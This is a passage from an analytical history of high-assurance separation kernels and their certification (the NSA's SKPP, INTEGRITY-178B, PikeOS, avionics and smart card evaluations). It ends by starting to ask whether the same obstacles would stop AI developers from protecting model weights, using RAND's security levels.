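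They also blame two cultures inside the NSA. The agency's security specialists trusted encryption devices with very high assurance, and took years to accept a product made from commercial parts. Its business staff knew how to manage large government contracts but saw little value in patents, licenses or open-source software. These attitudes probably delayed NetTop and reduced the agency's support for it. The same attitudes explain less about private companies, which could have bought a similar system without dealing with the NSA.

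Those companies were buying VMware. Meushaw and Simard cite its "dramatic growth" as proof of the commercial benefits of virtualization, and VMware described its customers as organizations of all sizes that used its products to simplify their IT. Such customers could run old and new software on one machine, or use fewer machines, and would benefit even if nobody attacked them. NetTop added a locked-down host and a careful arrangement of virtual machines, which were worth paying for only if the buyer feared an attack. The comparison suggests that customers bought the technology for ordinary IT savings and that the extra security attracted few more of them. The comparison is uneven, however, because VMware marketed its products widely and NetTop's licensees did not.

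Interviews from a later European project suggest the same. Toulemonde, Brygier and colleagues (2015), in *MILS*, contacted 245 professionals outside the project and interviewed 39 of them in 2013, in fields such as energy, medicine, telecommunications and home automation. Interviewees liked partitioning because it let them combine several devices into one and keep their old applications, and they also saw that it could isolate critical programs. Only those in regulated industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, required certification. Interviewees thought certification would raise the costs of consumer products and delay them without giving buyers anything they valued.

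The sample was small, and the interviewers used the same calls to promote their own separation technology. If the promotion affected the answers, it should have made them more favorable to certification, so the interviews strengthen the case that demand was weak, at least for certificates. With better marketing, NetTop might have won some commercial customers, but they would probably have bought it mainly to get rid of the extra computers on their desks.

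## Why the NSA withdrew its separation kernel profile in 2011

The NSA withdrew the SKPP in September 2011, four years after publishing it and three years after the first kernel passed evaluation under it. Some blame the withdrawal for the narrow market because it removed the only American standard buyers could use to check a separation kernel. If they are right, vendors should have won customers outside defense and aviation before 2011 and lost them afterwards.

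### Four years of drafting

Planning for the profile began in 2003, and the NSA assigned four analysts from the MITRE Corporation and the Naval Postgraduate School to write it. They started from an unpublished draft by members of The Open Group. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* (Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) attributes the slow progress mainly to the novelty of the work. The SKPP was the first product profile that the US government had sanctioned for "high robustness", and the NSA had manuals for writing profiles only at the basic and medium levels.

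Robustness is the Defense Department's term for the strength of a protection combined with the assurance that it works. Basic robustness is enough against accidents and casual mischief. High robustness is for valuable data that a hostile state may try to steal, according to Jaenicke and Edwards in *Cyber security robustness of an embedded computing system*. Nguyen, Levin and Irvine wrote in *High Robustness Requirements in a Common Criteria Protection Profile* that the draft profile should also apply to products other than real-time and embedded systems.

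At the center of the profile is a rule about which flows of information the kernel may permit. It uses two lists. The partition list, P2P, gives the pairs of partitions that may communicate. The program list, S2R, gives the particular resources, such as a block of memory, that each program may use. In the early drafts, a program *s* could use a resource *r* in mode *m* (read or write) only if both lists permitted it:

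allowed(*s*, *r*, *m*) = (*s*, *r*, *m*) ∈ S2R and (partition of *s*, partition of *r*, *m*) ∈ P2P

A security officer could read the short partition list and know the limits on what any program could do, no matter how many programs were added.

This rule lasted two years. In August 2006 the authors loosened it for vendors who wanted to enforce only one of the lists. In September the NSA told them to let an entry for a single program override the entry for its partition. Objections followed, among them that a profile shouldn't dictate how vendors build a kernel, and in October the authors submitted a simpler version, which became final. They describe it as more complicated and less restrictive than the rule they had started with:

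| Partition list | Program list | Original rule | Final rule, both lists enforced | Final rule, program list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | Permits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Permits | No entry | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forbids | Permits | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

In the bottom right case, data can pass between partitions that the partition list keeps apart. Levin and colleagues concede that if a vendor chose this option, the profile's covert channel requirements "would be vacuous", because there would be no partition rules to break. They suggest that vendors implement the original rule as the default.

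Green Hills had begun its evaluation in April 2005, so the draft rule changed while its laboratory was working. Another laboratory then examined the profile itself from December 2006 to July 2007, according to the *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03* (2007).

### What the profile added to EAL6

The SKPP started from the standard EAL6 requirements and replaced some of them with stricter ones from EAL7. EAL6, for example, required the vendor's tests to cover the low-level design, while the SKPP, like EAL7, required tests down to the source code. The SKPP also adopted EAL7's use of formal methods.

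The profile added its own requirements where the Common Criteria had no suitable ones. Vendors had to show that the kernel started up securely, since a kernel that loads a corrupted configuration will enforce the wrong rules. They also had to supply evidence about the hardware. Levin and colleagues note that even a product meeting EAL7 would not have counted as highly robust if its evaluation excluded the hardware. The profile also required a covert channel analysis, a plan for maintaining the certificate, and penetration tests by the NSA. Green Hills Software counted 133 requirements beyond the 154 of EAL7, although it published the count while attacking a competitor.

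The hardware requirement was manageable for INTEGRITY-178B because the evaluated product was simple. SAIC's *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel Security Target* (2008) describes a single card that needed only power from the machine around it. The product had no device drivers, file system or user logins. A system architect listed the partitions and the permitted flows in a file before the machine started, and nobody could reassign shared resources while it ran.

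An office workstation is far harder to describe to an evaluator. It has startup firmware, a graphics processor, and disk and network controllers that can write to memory on their own. Chip makers rarely publish complete designs of these parts, and a separation kernel vendor has little power to make them do so.

### Selling the certificate to businesses

On November 17, 2008, the day before the official certificate ceremony, Green Hills Software (2008) announced a subsidiary called INTEGRITY Global Security. It would offer companies safe web browsing on office PCs and protection for databases, online payments and industrial control systems. Its chief executive, David Chandler, had been head of sales at Green Hills, which by then sold more than $100 million of software a year. According to Prickett Morgan (2008), in *Green Hills spins out military Integrity for masses*, the plan was to run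 INTEGRITY underneath Windows, Linux and Solaris on x64 processors, the kind in ordinary PCs and servers.

The certificate suited this plan poorly because it covered a PowerPC card, so a bank that put INTEGRITY on its x64 servers would be using hardware outside the evaluation. The announcement omitted this limit and included a promise of "absolutely secure and totally reliable software". An experienced defense buyer would have looked up the evaluated configuration, but the companies the subsidiary hoped to reach had less practice at reading certification documents.

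Even the advertised grade was open to question, since the SKPP claims no EAL. Levin and colleagues asked NIAP why the product's certificate listed EAL6+. NIAP answered in December 2008 that the product's security target covered "the intent" of all the EAL6 requirements and some from EAL7. Levin and colleagues replied in their paper that no published criteria existed for such a judgment. They objected to the label and did not suggest that the kernel was weak.

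Wind River, a larger maker of embedded software, had a rival kernel under evaluation. Help Net Security's *Software platform enabling multilevel secure systems for national security* reported that the company had developed VxWorks MILS 2.0 to conform to the SKPP and that NIAP listed it as "In Evaluation". The next release, 2.1, added a high-assurance network stack. Wind River said the evaluation was for EAL6+ and high robustness, but it never led to an SKPP certificate.

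Green Hills received a second certificate in January 2011, for a newer version of its kernel on the same model of card. Green Hills Software (2011) advertised that this version added support for networking, file systems and a standard programming interface for avionics. In total, the SKPP led to certificates for only two versions of one company's kernel.

### The NSA's stated reasons

The NSA withdrew the profile seven months after that second certificate. sec-certs' *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* dates the withdrawal to September 1, 2011. The existing certificates were not revoked, and the later one ran until November 2014.

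NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* gives the official reason for the withdrawal in one sentence. While supporting SKPP evaluations, the agency had run into difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when applied to complex commodity platforms". For details, the NSA referred readers to an email to vendors, a question-and-answer sheet and a paper of March 2010, *Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations*. These are no longer easy to find, so outsiders have only this summary and can't tell how much weight the agency gave each difficulty.

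INTEGRITY-178B's record suggests why maintenance and scale would have been a problem on workstations. Extending its certificate to the F-35's panoramic cockpit display required an analysis of how the changes affected security, cited in the *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2009) from CCEVS, NIAP's evaluation program. An eleven-month wait was tolerable for one board in an aircraft that will fly for decades.

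Suppose instead that a vendor supports ten workstation models and that their makers replace each model every two years. Five new models would then need an extension each year. At eleven months each, that is 55 months of work a year, so four or five evaluations would always be running for a single kernel. The NSA took part in every evaluation at EAL5 or above, so its specialists would have had to work on all of them.

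The agency gave no figures for cost. On complexity, it had support from McDermott, Montrose and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory, who built secure virtualization software themselves. *Separation Virtual Machine Monitors*, their paper, agreed with the NSA that separation kernels were stronger than any alternative, but also that building them on modern commodity hardware was "no longer justifiable". They blamed the hardware's steady accumulation of features.

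*Xenon Enterprise Scale Separation VMM Systems* (Li and Velazquez, 2019) describes a modified version of Xen, a widely used program for running virtual machines, that applies the rules of a separation kernel. The developers removed features that Windows and Linux didn't need, and the system erases memory before another virtual machine can use it. Administrators list the requests that each virtual machine may make of Xen, and they can forbid two groups of machines from running on the same computer at the same time. The module that enforces these rules is about a tenth the size of Xen's usual security module, so evaluators have less to examine. But the rest of the modified Xen is still in the trusted computing base, which is therefore much larger than that of a true separation kernel.

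### A certified kernel in an insecure system

The NSA also had an objection that applied to any certified kernel, even on simple hardware. It said that SKPP conformance alone did not give enough confidence that a larger system containing the kernel would protect national security information. This objection rests on the premises that a kernel's certificate provides no evidence about the system built on it and that accreditation concerns the whole system. If both are true, the certificate does little to support the decision that matters to the user.

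The premise about evidence is too strong if taken literally. Rushby's argument for his encryption device depends on red being unable to send data directly to black, and a kernel's certificate is good evidence for that. But the certificate is not evidence that the bypass filter works, that the architect listed the right flows, or that a driver added later is safe.

The SKPP anticipated this gap. If an Unclassified partition may send data to a Secret one, and a guard passes approved messages back down, the permitted flows form a loop. The profile requires a set of flows without loops, which in this case excludes flows back down to Unclassified, and any program that causes a flow outside that set has to be trusted. The guard is such a program, but the kernel's evaluators never examine it, so the system's builder has to find other evidence that it works.

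The NSA had already posted guidance for embedded systems that use an evaluated separation kernel in January 2009, four months after the first SKPP certificate took effect. Its *IA Guidance Executive Summary* describes four scenarios. For three of them, the agency gave developers detailed advice on matters such as caches, direct memory access and covert channels. For the fourth, it advised them to redesign the system, because no reasonable guidance would protect it well enough. A system could therefore be unfit for use even with a properly evaluated kernel. But the guidance for the other three scenarios also assumed an evaluated kernel, which suggests that the NSA still found the evaluation useful.

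The premise about accreditation is true, but it was equally true under the Orange Book in 1985, and the government kept evaluating products for another 25 years. Something else must have changed by 2011, and the trouble with commodity platforms is the most likely explanation.

A kernel's certificate is weak evidence on its own, but it can be useful to the extent that it saves work for the people who examine the whole system. If ten systems use the same kernel on the same board, evaluators can examine the combination once and reuse the result for the other nine. They can reuse much less if every system has its own board and privileged drivers. MILS was meant to let many systems share the same combination, but systems in the embedded market tended to have their own boards and drivers.

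Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, the rival vendor, gave a related reason in Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020). He said NIAP considered any profile at EAL5 or above inadequate because security at those levels depends heavily on whether the kernel runs in, for example, an embedded device or a desktop PC, and evaluators cannot take that into account. This is only partly true of INTEGRITY-178B, whose evaluators knew which card it would run on but not what would surround the card. Naming the card also made the certificate less useful to anyone with different hardware.

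### Still a sound design

Aviation Today reported that the NSA still supported investment in separation kernels as "sound design choices for security-critical systems" and advised companies building one to keep consulting the SKPP. None of its reasons for withdrawing the profile implies that separation kernels fail to separate. The agency stopped certifying operating systems of every kind and shifted its focus to the evidence for complete systems.

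Defense contractors carried on much as before. In November 2011, two months after the withdrawal, SatNews' *Wind River + Rockwell Collins… Tying Tactical Technologies Together (MLS)* (2011) reported that Rockwell Collins had chosen VxWorks MILS for two products that connect networks of different classifications, although the kernel had no SKPP certificate and could no longer get one. Wind River (2013) was still advertising a new version as conforming to the SKPP, now as a foundation for systems that might need their own evaluation. It named industrial, medical and automotive customers as well as military ones.

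Green Hills also kept using the profile. Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* lists the documents it prepares for security customers, including a formal model and proof, a covert channel analysis and a vulnerability analysis for the customer's hardware. INTEGRITY-178 later passed evaluation as part of a Collins Aerospace training system for the Navy, which met "Raise the Bar", a 2018 government standard for connecting networks of different classifications. The official list of approved systems identifies the kernel as that product's operating system. The component evidence therefore remained in use after the withdrawal, but it now reaches evaluators through a defense program.

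### NIAP's narrower profiles

Since 2011 the American system has had two tracks. NIAP writes profiles for commercial products at basic robustness, equivalent to EAL1 or EAL2, as Jaenicke and Edwards explain. When a government program needs more robustness, the NSA helps it choose requirements and certifies products only as part of that program's system. Jaenicke and Edwards, one of whom works for Green Hills, compare this to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies systems that contain an operating system but does not certify the operating system separately.

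NIAP's current virtualization profile covers the commercial products closest to a separation kernel. Vendors can use it to show that their products have the expected isolation features and pass the prescribed tests. The profile does not replace the SKPP, because basic robustness requires neither formal proof nor resistance to a hostile state's best attackers.

Many more vendors take part under these lighter requirements. Rolf (2023), in *Secure by Design/Secure to Market/Secure by Default*, counted more than 215 products in over 1,000 configurations. The NSA also uses such products to protect classified data, through its Commercial Solutions for Classified program. NSA's *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes complete designs, drawn up by the agency, that combine components validated by NIAP. The designs layer these products so that an attacker who gets through one still faces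 another, whereas the SKPP put nearly all the evidence into one small component. The layered designs are also much easier to keep up to date, because the agency can replace a product in one layer without redoing years of proof.

### Europe's replacements

European researchers tried to fill the gap at the higher assurance levels. In March 2016, the EURO MILS research project completed a separation kernel profile requiring at least EAL5 plus additions. The published text still had a placeholder for the registration details. In *MILS Complete Separation Platform Protection Profile*, Furgel and Saftig proposed a version that also covered the underlying hardware, returning to one of the SKPP's most demanding ideas.

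A later project, certMILS, tried to make the requirements more flexible. Its *Base MILS Platform Protection Profile* (2018) describes the properties common to separation kernels, and vendors can add optional modules for further functions. A vendor of a very small kernel would not have to meet requirements for features it lacks. The project also checked how well the draft fitted existing kernels. *MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft* records the contributors' worry about producing yet another separation kernel profile that nobody needed.

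There is little public sign that vendors adopted either profile widely. SYSGO's renewals for PikeOS are evidence that high-assurance evaluation remained possible in Europe. But a vendor can obtain a Common Criteria certificate against its own security target without using a shared profile, which makes products harder for buyers to compare.

### Cause or consequence

High-assurance products were confined to defense and avionics long before the NSA withdrew the profile. Honeywell's SCOMP had found fewer than thirty buyers a generation earlier, when the government was promoting its highest rating. The SKPP was in force for four years, and for nearly three of them Green Hills had both a certificate and a subsidiary devoted to selling to businesses. If the lack of an official standard had been the main obstacle, sales outside defense and aviation should have taken off in those years.

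They are an imperfect test because the subsidiary opened during a financial crisis, three years is a short time to change how companies buy servers, and the certificate covered the wrong hardware. Without the subsidiary's sales figures, one can't rule out that it was making progress. Still, Green Hills' later publicity for the certified kernel is about aircraft and military systems, which would be odd if businesses had adopted it.

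The NSA's reasons also suggest that the withdrawal was mostly a consequence of these products' confinement to niches. Cost and the burden of maintaining a certificate had held back high-assurance products for decades. Both problems were worst on the commodity platforms that nearly every business used. Even if the agency had kept the SKPP, a vendor hoping to sell to banks would still have faced an evaluation for each new generation of servers.

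The withdrawal probably made it harder to sell separation kernels outside defense and avionics. Wind River could no longer expect a certificate that might have ended its rival's monopoly. Defense programs could still ask the NSA to examine a kernel as part of their systems, but a hospital or a bank had no NSA team to call on. It could either trust the vendor's claim that a product conformed to a retired standard or pay experts to read the evidence.

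## Why aircraft and defense programs kept buying, and where separation spread without top ratings

An aircraft maker has a reason to buy a separation kernel even if nobody ever attacks the aircraft. In older designs each function, such as the cockpit displays or fuel management, has its own computer, with its own case, power supply and wiring. Running several functions on one processor makes the aircraft lighter and cheaper to build. The maker then has to convince a regulator that a fault in one function cannot disturb the others, usually by using a partitioned kernel.

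### What aviation regulators ask for

ARINC 653, an industry standard from the 1990s, specifies how an operating system should divide an avionics computer into partitions. Each partition gets fixed memory and fixed time slots in a repeating schedule. In a 100-millisecond schedule, the displays might run for the first 50 milliseconds, fuel management for the next 30 and a maintenance log for the last 20. If the log program gets stuck in a loop, it wastes only its own 20 milliseconds, and the displays still start on time. Partitions exchange messages only over channels that the designer listed in advance, as in Rushby's separation kernel. The main difference is that ARINC 653 is meant to contain accidents, so it does not require vendors to look for covert channels.

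Although no law requires ARINC 653, aircraft makers write it into contracts because a program written for its standard interface can move from one vendor's operating system to another. The MILS vendors never agreed on such an interface.

The evidence falls under a different standard, DO-178C, which US and European regulators accept as a way to show that airborne software is safe enough. A manufacturer may propose another method but would have to persuade the regulator first, so DO-178C is compulsory in practice. The amount of work required depends on the worst outcome a software failure could cause.

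| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself, and people who did not write the software must check much of the work. When programs share a computer, DO-178C also requires the software that separates the partitions to meet the level of the most critical one. A kernel that runs beneath a single Level A function therefore needs Level A evidence, even if the other programs are trivial.

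This rule makes a good partitioning kernel valuable. Suppose a computer runs 30,000 lines of display software at Level A and a 170,000-line maintenance log at Level D. Suppose also that Level A evidence costs $70 a line, the middle of the trade estimate for avionics. Without partitions, a bug in the log could crash the displays, so all 200,000 lines need Level A evidence, which costs $14 million. With a 10,000-line partitioning kernel, only the kernel and the displays need Level A evidence, which costs $2.8 million, and the log needs only the much lighter Level D work. The kernel's vendor can also sell the same evidence to the next aircraft program.

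The saving recurs whenever somebody updates the log. Engineers analyze what the change could affect, and if the partitions contain those effects, they retest the log and keep the existing evidence for the displays. Over the decades an aircraft stays in service, these repeated savings may be worth more than the first one.

Demand for this evidence continues, partly because the hardware has become harder to analyze. Programs on different cores compete for the same cache and memory, so one partition can slow another enough to make it miss a deadline. This is the accidental version of the shared-cache problem that worried Rushby. In June 2026, Rapita and Wind River announced a joint product to guide avionics programs through DO-178C on multicore processors, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Integrated DO-178C multicore certification solution will debut from Rapita, Wind River*.

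### Safety evidence and hostile code

Safety evidence does not show that a system can withstand an attacker. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* recounts that in 2013, professional attackers hired by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, targeted an autonomous Boeing helicopter before it was refitted to run seL4. Boeing had designed this original version for safety, but the attackers gained enough access that they could crash it or send it wherever they liked.

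Security evidence also costs far more than safety evidence. At the trade estimate of $1,000 a line for a MILS kernel, a complete safety file may account for less than a tenth of the cost of the evidence a vendor needs. Meeting aviation's own security rules doesn't supply the missing evidence either. Aviation Today reported in 2020 that the Federal Aviation Administration was imposing security conditions on individual aircraft designs and planned to turn them into a general rule. The matching industry standard is DO-326A. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills, praising his product, said that the SKPP had "much more stringent security requirements" than DO-326A, which means that an airliner's builder can satisfy the regulator with much less.

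So civil aviation explains why companies that make partitioning kernels have steady customers. It does not explain who paid for EAL6+.

### Defense programs that pay for the rest

Defense programs did most of the buying. Jaenicke and Edwards wrote in late 2020 that programs needing high robustness still specified requirements based on the SKPP, nine years after the NSA withdrew it. In these programs, the buyer writes the requirement into the contract and pays for the work, so the vendor doesn't have to guess how many other customers will want the assurance evidence.

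The cost of assurance is also small compared with the price of the equipment. LOCK's assurance evidence would cost about $6.6 million at $150 an hour. Spread over 1,000 F-35 fighters, fewer than Lockheed Martin has built, that is $6,600 per aircraft, less than 0.01% of its price of around $80 million. A cockpit display also does the same job for years, so there is time for an evaluation that would take too long for an office PC product to survive.

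Aviation Today's article named the following platforms:

| Kernel | Platform | Position in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| INTEGRITY-178 | Lockheed Martin F-35 fighter | In use |
| INTEGRITY-178 | C-130J military transport | In use |
| INTEGRITY-178 | Sikorsky S-92 helicopter | In use in the cockpit display system |
| INTEGRITY-178 | US Navy combat training system, TCTS II | Selected in January 2020 |
| PikeOS | Airbus A400M military transport | In use at the loadmaster's workstation |
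| PikeOS | Airbus H160M military helicopter | Planned, in Thales's FlytX avionics |

The S-92 also carries civilian passengers, for example to oil platforms, so it is a case of the safety market buying the same product. The training system is closer to what Rushby had in mind because it runs four encryption channels at once, for data from Unclassified to Top Secret. It later met "Raise the Bar", and Green Hills Software says no other real-time operating system has been part of such a certification. The company prepares safety and security evidence for a single product, so a military aircraft can use both.

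PikeOS has a lower but more recent rating. *PikeOS Separation Kernel, Version 5.1.3* (2022), published by BSI, Germany's information security agency, lists a BSI certificate at EAL5 with additions, including the strictest of the Common Criteria's attack tests. The certificate is valid until September 19, 2027 and covers x86, ARM and PowerPC processors, whereas the 2008 INTEGRITY-178B certificate covered a single card. A second certificate, listed in sec-certs as claiming no protection profile, covers two NXP processors until September 2028. SYSGO evidently kept up with changing hardware at a somewhat lower level of assurance.

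SYSGO's new business still appears to be in defense and aviation. In June 2026, Military Embedded Systems' *SYSGO will support SAETA II program with European safety-critical software* reported that the company had offered to support Spain's next combat training system, a program led by Airbus. This was an offer, not an order. Thales has owned SYSGO since 2012, so the use of PikeOS in Thales's FlytX avionics is weak evidence of demand on the open market.

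### Smart cards, the largest exception

The idea that high assurance never left defense and avionics fails badly for smart cards, the chips in bank cards, passports and SIM cards. These are also the most common products in the Common Criteria system. sec-certs' *Common Criteria* puts smart cards and related chips at 32.8% of all the certificates ever issued. A copy of Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List* from July 2025 shows 708 of them among the 1,794 products with valid certificates. The levels for all products were:

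| Level, including additions | Valid certificates, July 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No EAL | 521 | 29% |
| EAL1 to EAL3 | 371 | 21% |
| EAL4 | 383 | 21% |
| EAL5 | 346 | 19% |
| EAL6 | 168 | 9% |
| EAL7 | 5 | under 1% |

The portal does not divide these levels by product type, but the official Common Criteria list of February 18, 2026 has 20 smart card products certified that year. Thirteen are at EAL5, three at EAL6, two at EAL4 and two at EAL2. If these are typical, cards and chips account for most of the 519 certificates at EAL5 or above.

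Vendors still get new products certified at these levels. The *2024 CC Statistics Report* from jtsec, a Spanish testing laboratory, counted 382 products certified in 2024, including 75 at EAL5, 49 at EAL6 and one at EAL7. France, the Netherlands and Germany issued 500 of the 519 valid certificates at EAL5 or above. The United States issued none because its current profiles do not use the upper levels.

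An EAL6 chip and an EAL6+ separation kernel have not passed the same examination. But companies can take ordinary commercial products such as chips through the upper levels year after year, and the evaluation system can handle them, so separation products did not stay in defense and avionics because high-level evaluation is unworkable for commercial products.

This is possible partly because European rules require a certificate for the cards in truck drivers' tachographs and for devices that create legally binding electronic signatures, and governments ask for one when they buy passports and identity cards. Vendors also share a set of requirements. The protection profile for security chips was the most widely used profile in 2024, with 80 products. The chip makers maintain it themselves. Eurosmart's *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026) announced a new version that the industry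 association had written and the German agency had certified.

The cards also achieve the reuse that MILS promised. *Chain of trust* (2024) studies how certificates refer to one another, and the official list has many examples. Samsung's S3D384E chip has its own certificate at EAL6+, and the Korean company KOMSCO puts its passport software on that chip and has the combination certified at EAL5+. The evaluators of the combination can build on the chip's evidence. Without this reuse, chips with hundreds of variants would need far more work. A chip maker can also spread the cost over very large numbers of cards.

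Finally, the products change slowly. In December 2025 Thales renewed the certificate of a card platform that it had first certified in 2017.

### Caernarvon, a card with a general operating system

A card chip with one narrow job is an easier case than a separation kernel. IBM's Caernarvon project tried something closer to the kernels in this history, a smart card operating system that could run programs from organizations that did not trust one another. Paul Karger, one of its developers, had worked on Digital's canceled VAX kernel. *Lessons Learned Building the Caernarvon High-Assurance Smart Card Operating System* (Karger, McIntosh and colleagues, 2010) describes about 47,000 lines of code aimed at EAL7.

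Caernarvon enforced rules based on labels that organizations could define themselves, instead of the fixed military labels that had put off commercial buyers of Orange Book systems. An airline could issue a loyalty card and add a hotel chain to it years later without giving the hotel's program access to the airline's data.

The project initially involved seven organizations in five countries, among them Philips Semiconductors, which made the chip. They needed legal agreements to share its secret details, since the operating system relied on the chip to keep programs apart. The actual costs are confidential, but Karger and his colleagues published the shares over four years:

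| Work | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Operating system development and documentation | 44% |
| Testing | 24% |
| Formal modeling | 10% |
| Vulnerability analysis | 9% |
| Evaluation of software and hardware | 7% |
| Hardware documentation | 6% |

Only a tenth of the money went to formal modeling, which found a security problem in the informal policy. Code review found another in the digital signature software, where a tempting shortcut always set one bit of a number to the same value. That number has to be completely random, because an attacker who knows even one bit of it can eventually recover the secret signing key.

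To keep their funding, the partners finished the system's cryptographic library early. It earned the first EAL5+ certificate for such a library, and Philips sold it to other customers, but finishing it early delayed the operating system. Karger and his colleagues warn that sponsors commonly lose patience with high-assurance projects and often cancel them just before completion. By 2010 Karger's team was convinced that an EAL7 card operating system was feasible, but it reported no certificate for one.

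Demand was the more serious problem. A 2004 presidential directive had called for federal employee cards "strongly resistant to identity fraud, tampering, counterfeiting, and terrorist exploitation", and new rules for electronic passports had also raised hopes. But when agencies bought cards, they required only EAL4 or EAL5. Karger and colleagues concluded that a cheaper, less secure product will always win unless the buyer demands more security. They also described how the Air Force had once been kept from requiring a B2 system because buyers and vendors were each waiting for the other to move first.

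Later certificates weaken the word "always". The security chip profile requires at least EAL4 with additions, but many chip makers now certify at EAL6. In 2022 Thales obtained EAL7 for the Java virtual machine in its MultiApp card platform, and sec-certs lists another Thales card product at EAL7 in February 2026. Competition may have pushed the levels up, or reuse may have made the extra evidence easier to produce. Thales also chose a smaller target than IBM had. The 2022 certificate covers only the virtual machine, while the MultiApp platform around it is certified at EAL6+.

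### Phones, cars and railways

A modern phone contains several kinds of separation, with very different ratings. The small chips that hold payment keys and SIM credentials have the highest traditional ratings, and NXP's recent ones are certified at EAL5+. Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects keys and fingerprint or face data, runs a customized version of L4, the family of small kernels that includes seL4. The official list contains no high rating for that kernel, though Apple had the iPhone 16 Pro's authentication for Apple Pay certified at EAL2+ in 2025.

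Google went much further with pKVM, a small hypervisor that protects virtual machines on Android phones even from Android itself. ICCC, the international Common Criteria conference, scheduled a talk by Google and the laboratory DEKRA on pKVM's evaluation at SESIP 5. SESIP adapts the Common Criteria to connected devices, and its highest level, 5, requires the same attack testing as a bank card chip. The program lists a Huawei talk in the same session on certifying HongMeng, the microkernel in Huawei's newer phones, for which the company has announced an EAL6+ certificate. Both are mass-market products with high security ratings, outside the defense niche.

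In cars, the rating that matters most is usually for safety. ISO 26262 grades automotive functions from A to D, much as DO-178C does for aircraft, and railways have their own standards with a similar scale. PikeOS competes in both the car and railway markets. Railway International's *SYSGO*, a trade listing, includes ISO 26262 and DO-178C among the standards the company supports and also advertises PikeOS's EAL5+ security certificate to railway buyers. The listing does not show how many railways asked for the security certificate.

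Two systems from the L4 family have also reached the car industry. The Chinese carmaker NIO uses seL4 in its vehicle operating system, relying on the kernel's proofs rather than an EAL rating. The supplier Elektrobit has based a hypervisor on L4Re, a German system. According to PresseBox, L4Re's separation kernel received a new EAL4+ certificate in April 2026, one of the first that Germany issued under the European Union's own scheme. EAL4+ is a moderate rating, and the certificate covers a particular security version, which may not be the one used in cars.

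Cloud companies rely on hypervisors to separate their customers on shared servers, generally without a high-assurance certificate for the hypervisor.

### What the buyers had in common

The successful cases tend to share four conditions. First, a buyer or regulator required the evidence. Second, the product had a small function that stayed the same for years. Third, somebody could cover the fixed cost by selling many copies or passing it on to a customer. Fourth, separation saved money or hardware even if nobody attacked the system. The table compares successes and failures on these conditions, with the exceptions in italics.

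| Case | Who required the evidence | Small, stable function | Who absorbed the cost | Benefit without an attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics partitioning | Aviation regulators | Yes | Aircraft programs | Fewer computers, cheaper updates | Widely used, with safety evidence |
| INTEGRITY-178 in defense | Program contracts | Yes | Governments | Fewer computers | EAL6+ and continued use |
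| Smart card chips | Governments and regulators | Yes | Buyers of many cards | *Little* | Hundreds of high certificates |
| PikeOS in cars and railways | Regulators, for safety | Yes | Vehicle makers | Fewer computers | Safety evidence, with EAL5+ available |
| pKVM | *No known outside buyer* | Small, but updated with Android | Google | *Little* | SESIP 5 |
| Caernarvon | Nobody above EAL5 | Small, but broad | The partners | Several programs on one card | No EAL7 certificate by 2010 |
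| SCOMP | Agencies, which often relented | Yes | Honeywell, on under 30 sales | Little | A1 rating, but a loss |
| NetTop | Government accreditors | *No* | The NSA and its licensees | Fewer PCs | Several thousand government systems, at moderate assurance |

The idea of separation spread because it let customers use fewer computers, but that benefit does little to explain the high security ratings. Customers who wanted fewer computers were often satisfied with a safety certificate or none at all, while smart card chips earned high ratings even though they offer little besides security.

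A requirement matters more if buyers enforce it at the level it sets. The agencies that considered SCOMP and the governments that bought identity cards asked for strong security in their policies, then accepted less in their contracts. Aviation regulators do not accept less, because an aircraft cannot enter service without the required evidence.

Eight cases with known outcomes can't establish which conditions are necessary, especially since a product with a small function is often also cheap to evaluate and easy to sell in large numbers. pKVM is an awkward case because Google controls the hypervisor, Android and some of the phones, so it could decide the evidence was worth having and pay for it without waiting for a customer to ask.

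## Whether the same obstacles would stop AI developers

A frontier AI developer's most valuable files are its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The history of separation products suggests an argument that developers will not use such products to protect their weights:

1. High-assurance separation products failed commercially because of weak demand, high cost, slow evaluation and missing software.
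2. AI developers face the same four obstacles.
3. So AI developers will not adopt these products.

The argument has a gap even if both premises are true. Nearly all the failures were failures to sell. Digital canceled the VAX kernel because it did not expect enough customers, but an AI developer protecting its own servers would be both vendor and customer. For the argument to hold, each obstacle would have to deter a company that isn't trying to sell anything. "Adopt" is also ambiguous, since a developer could separate its systems without buying a certified kernel.

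### RAND's security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American research organization. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff of frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The upper three ask for much more:

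| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Minimal code around the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware; eight layers |

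Confidential computing means that the processor encrypts a program's memory and stops even the machine's own operating system from reading it.

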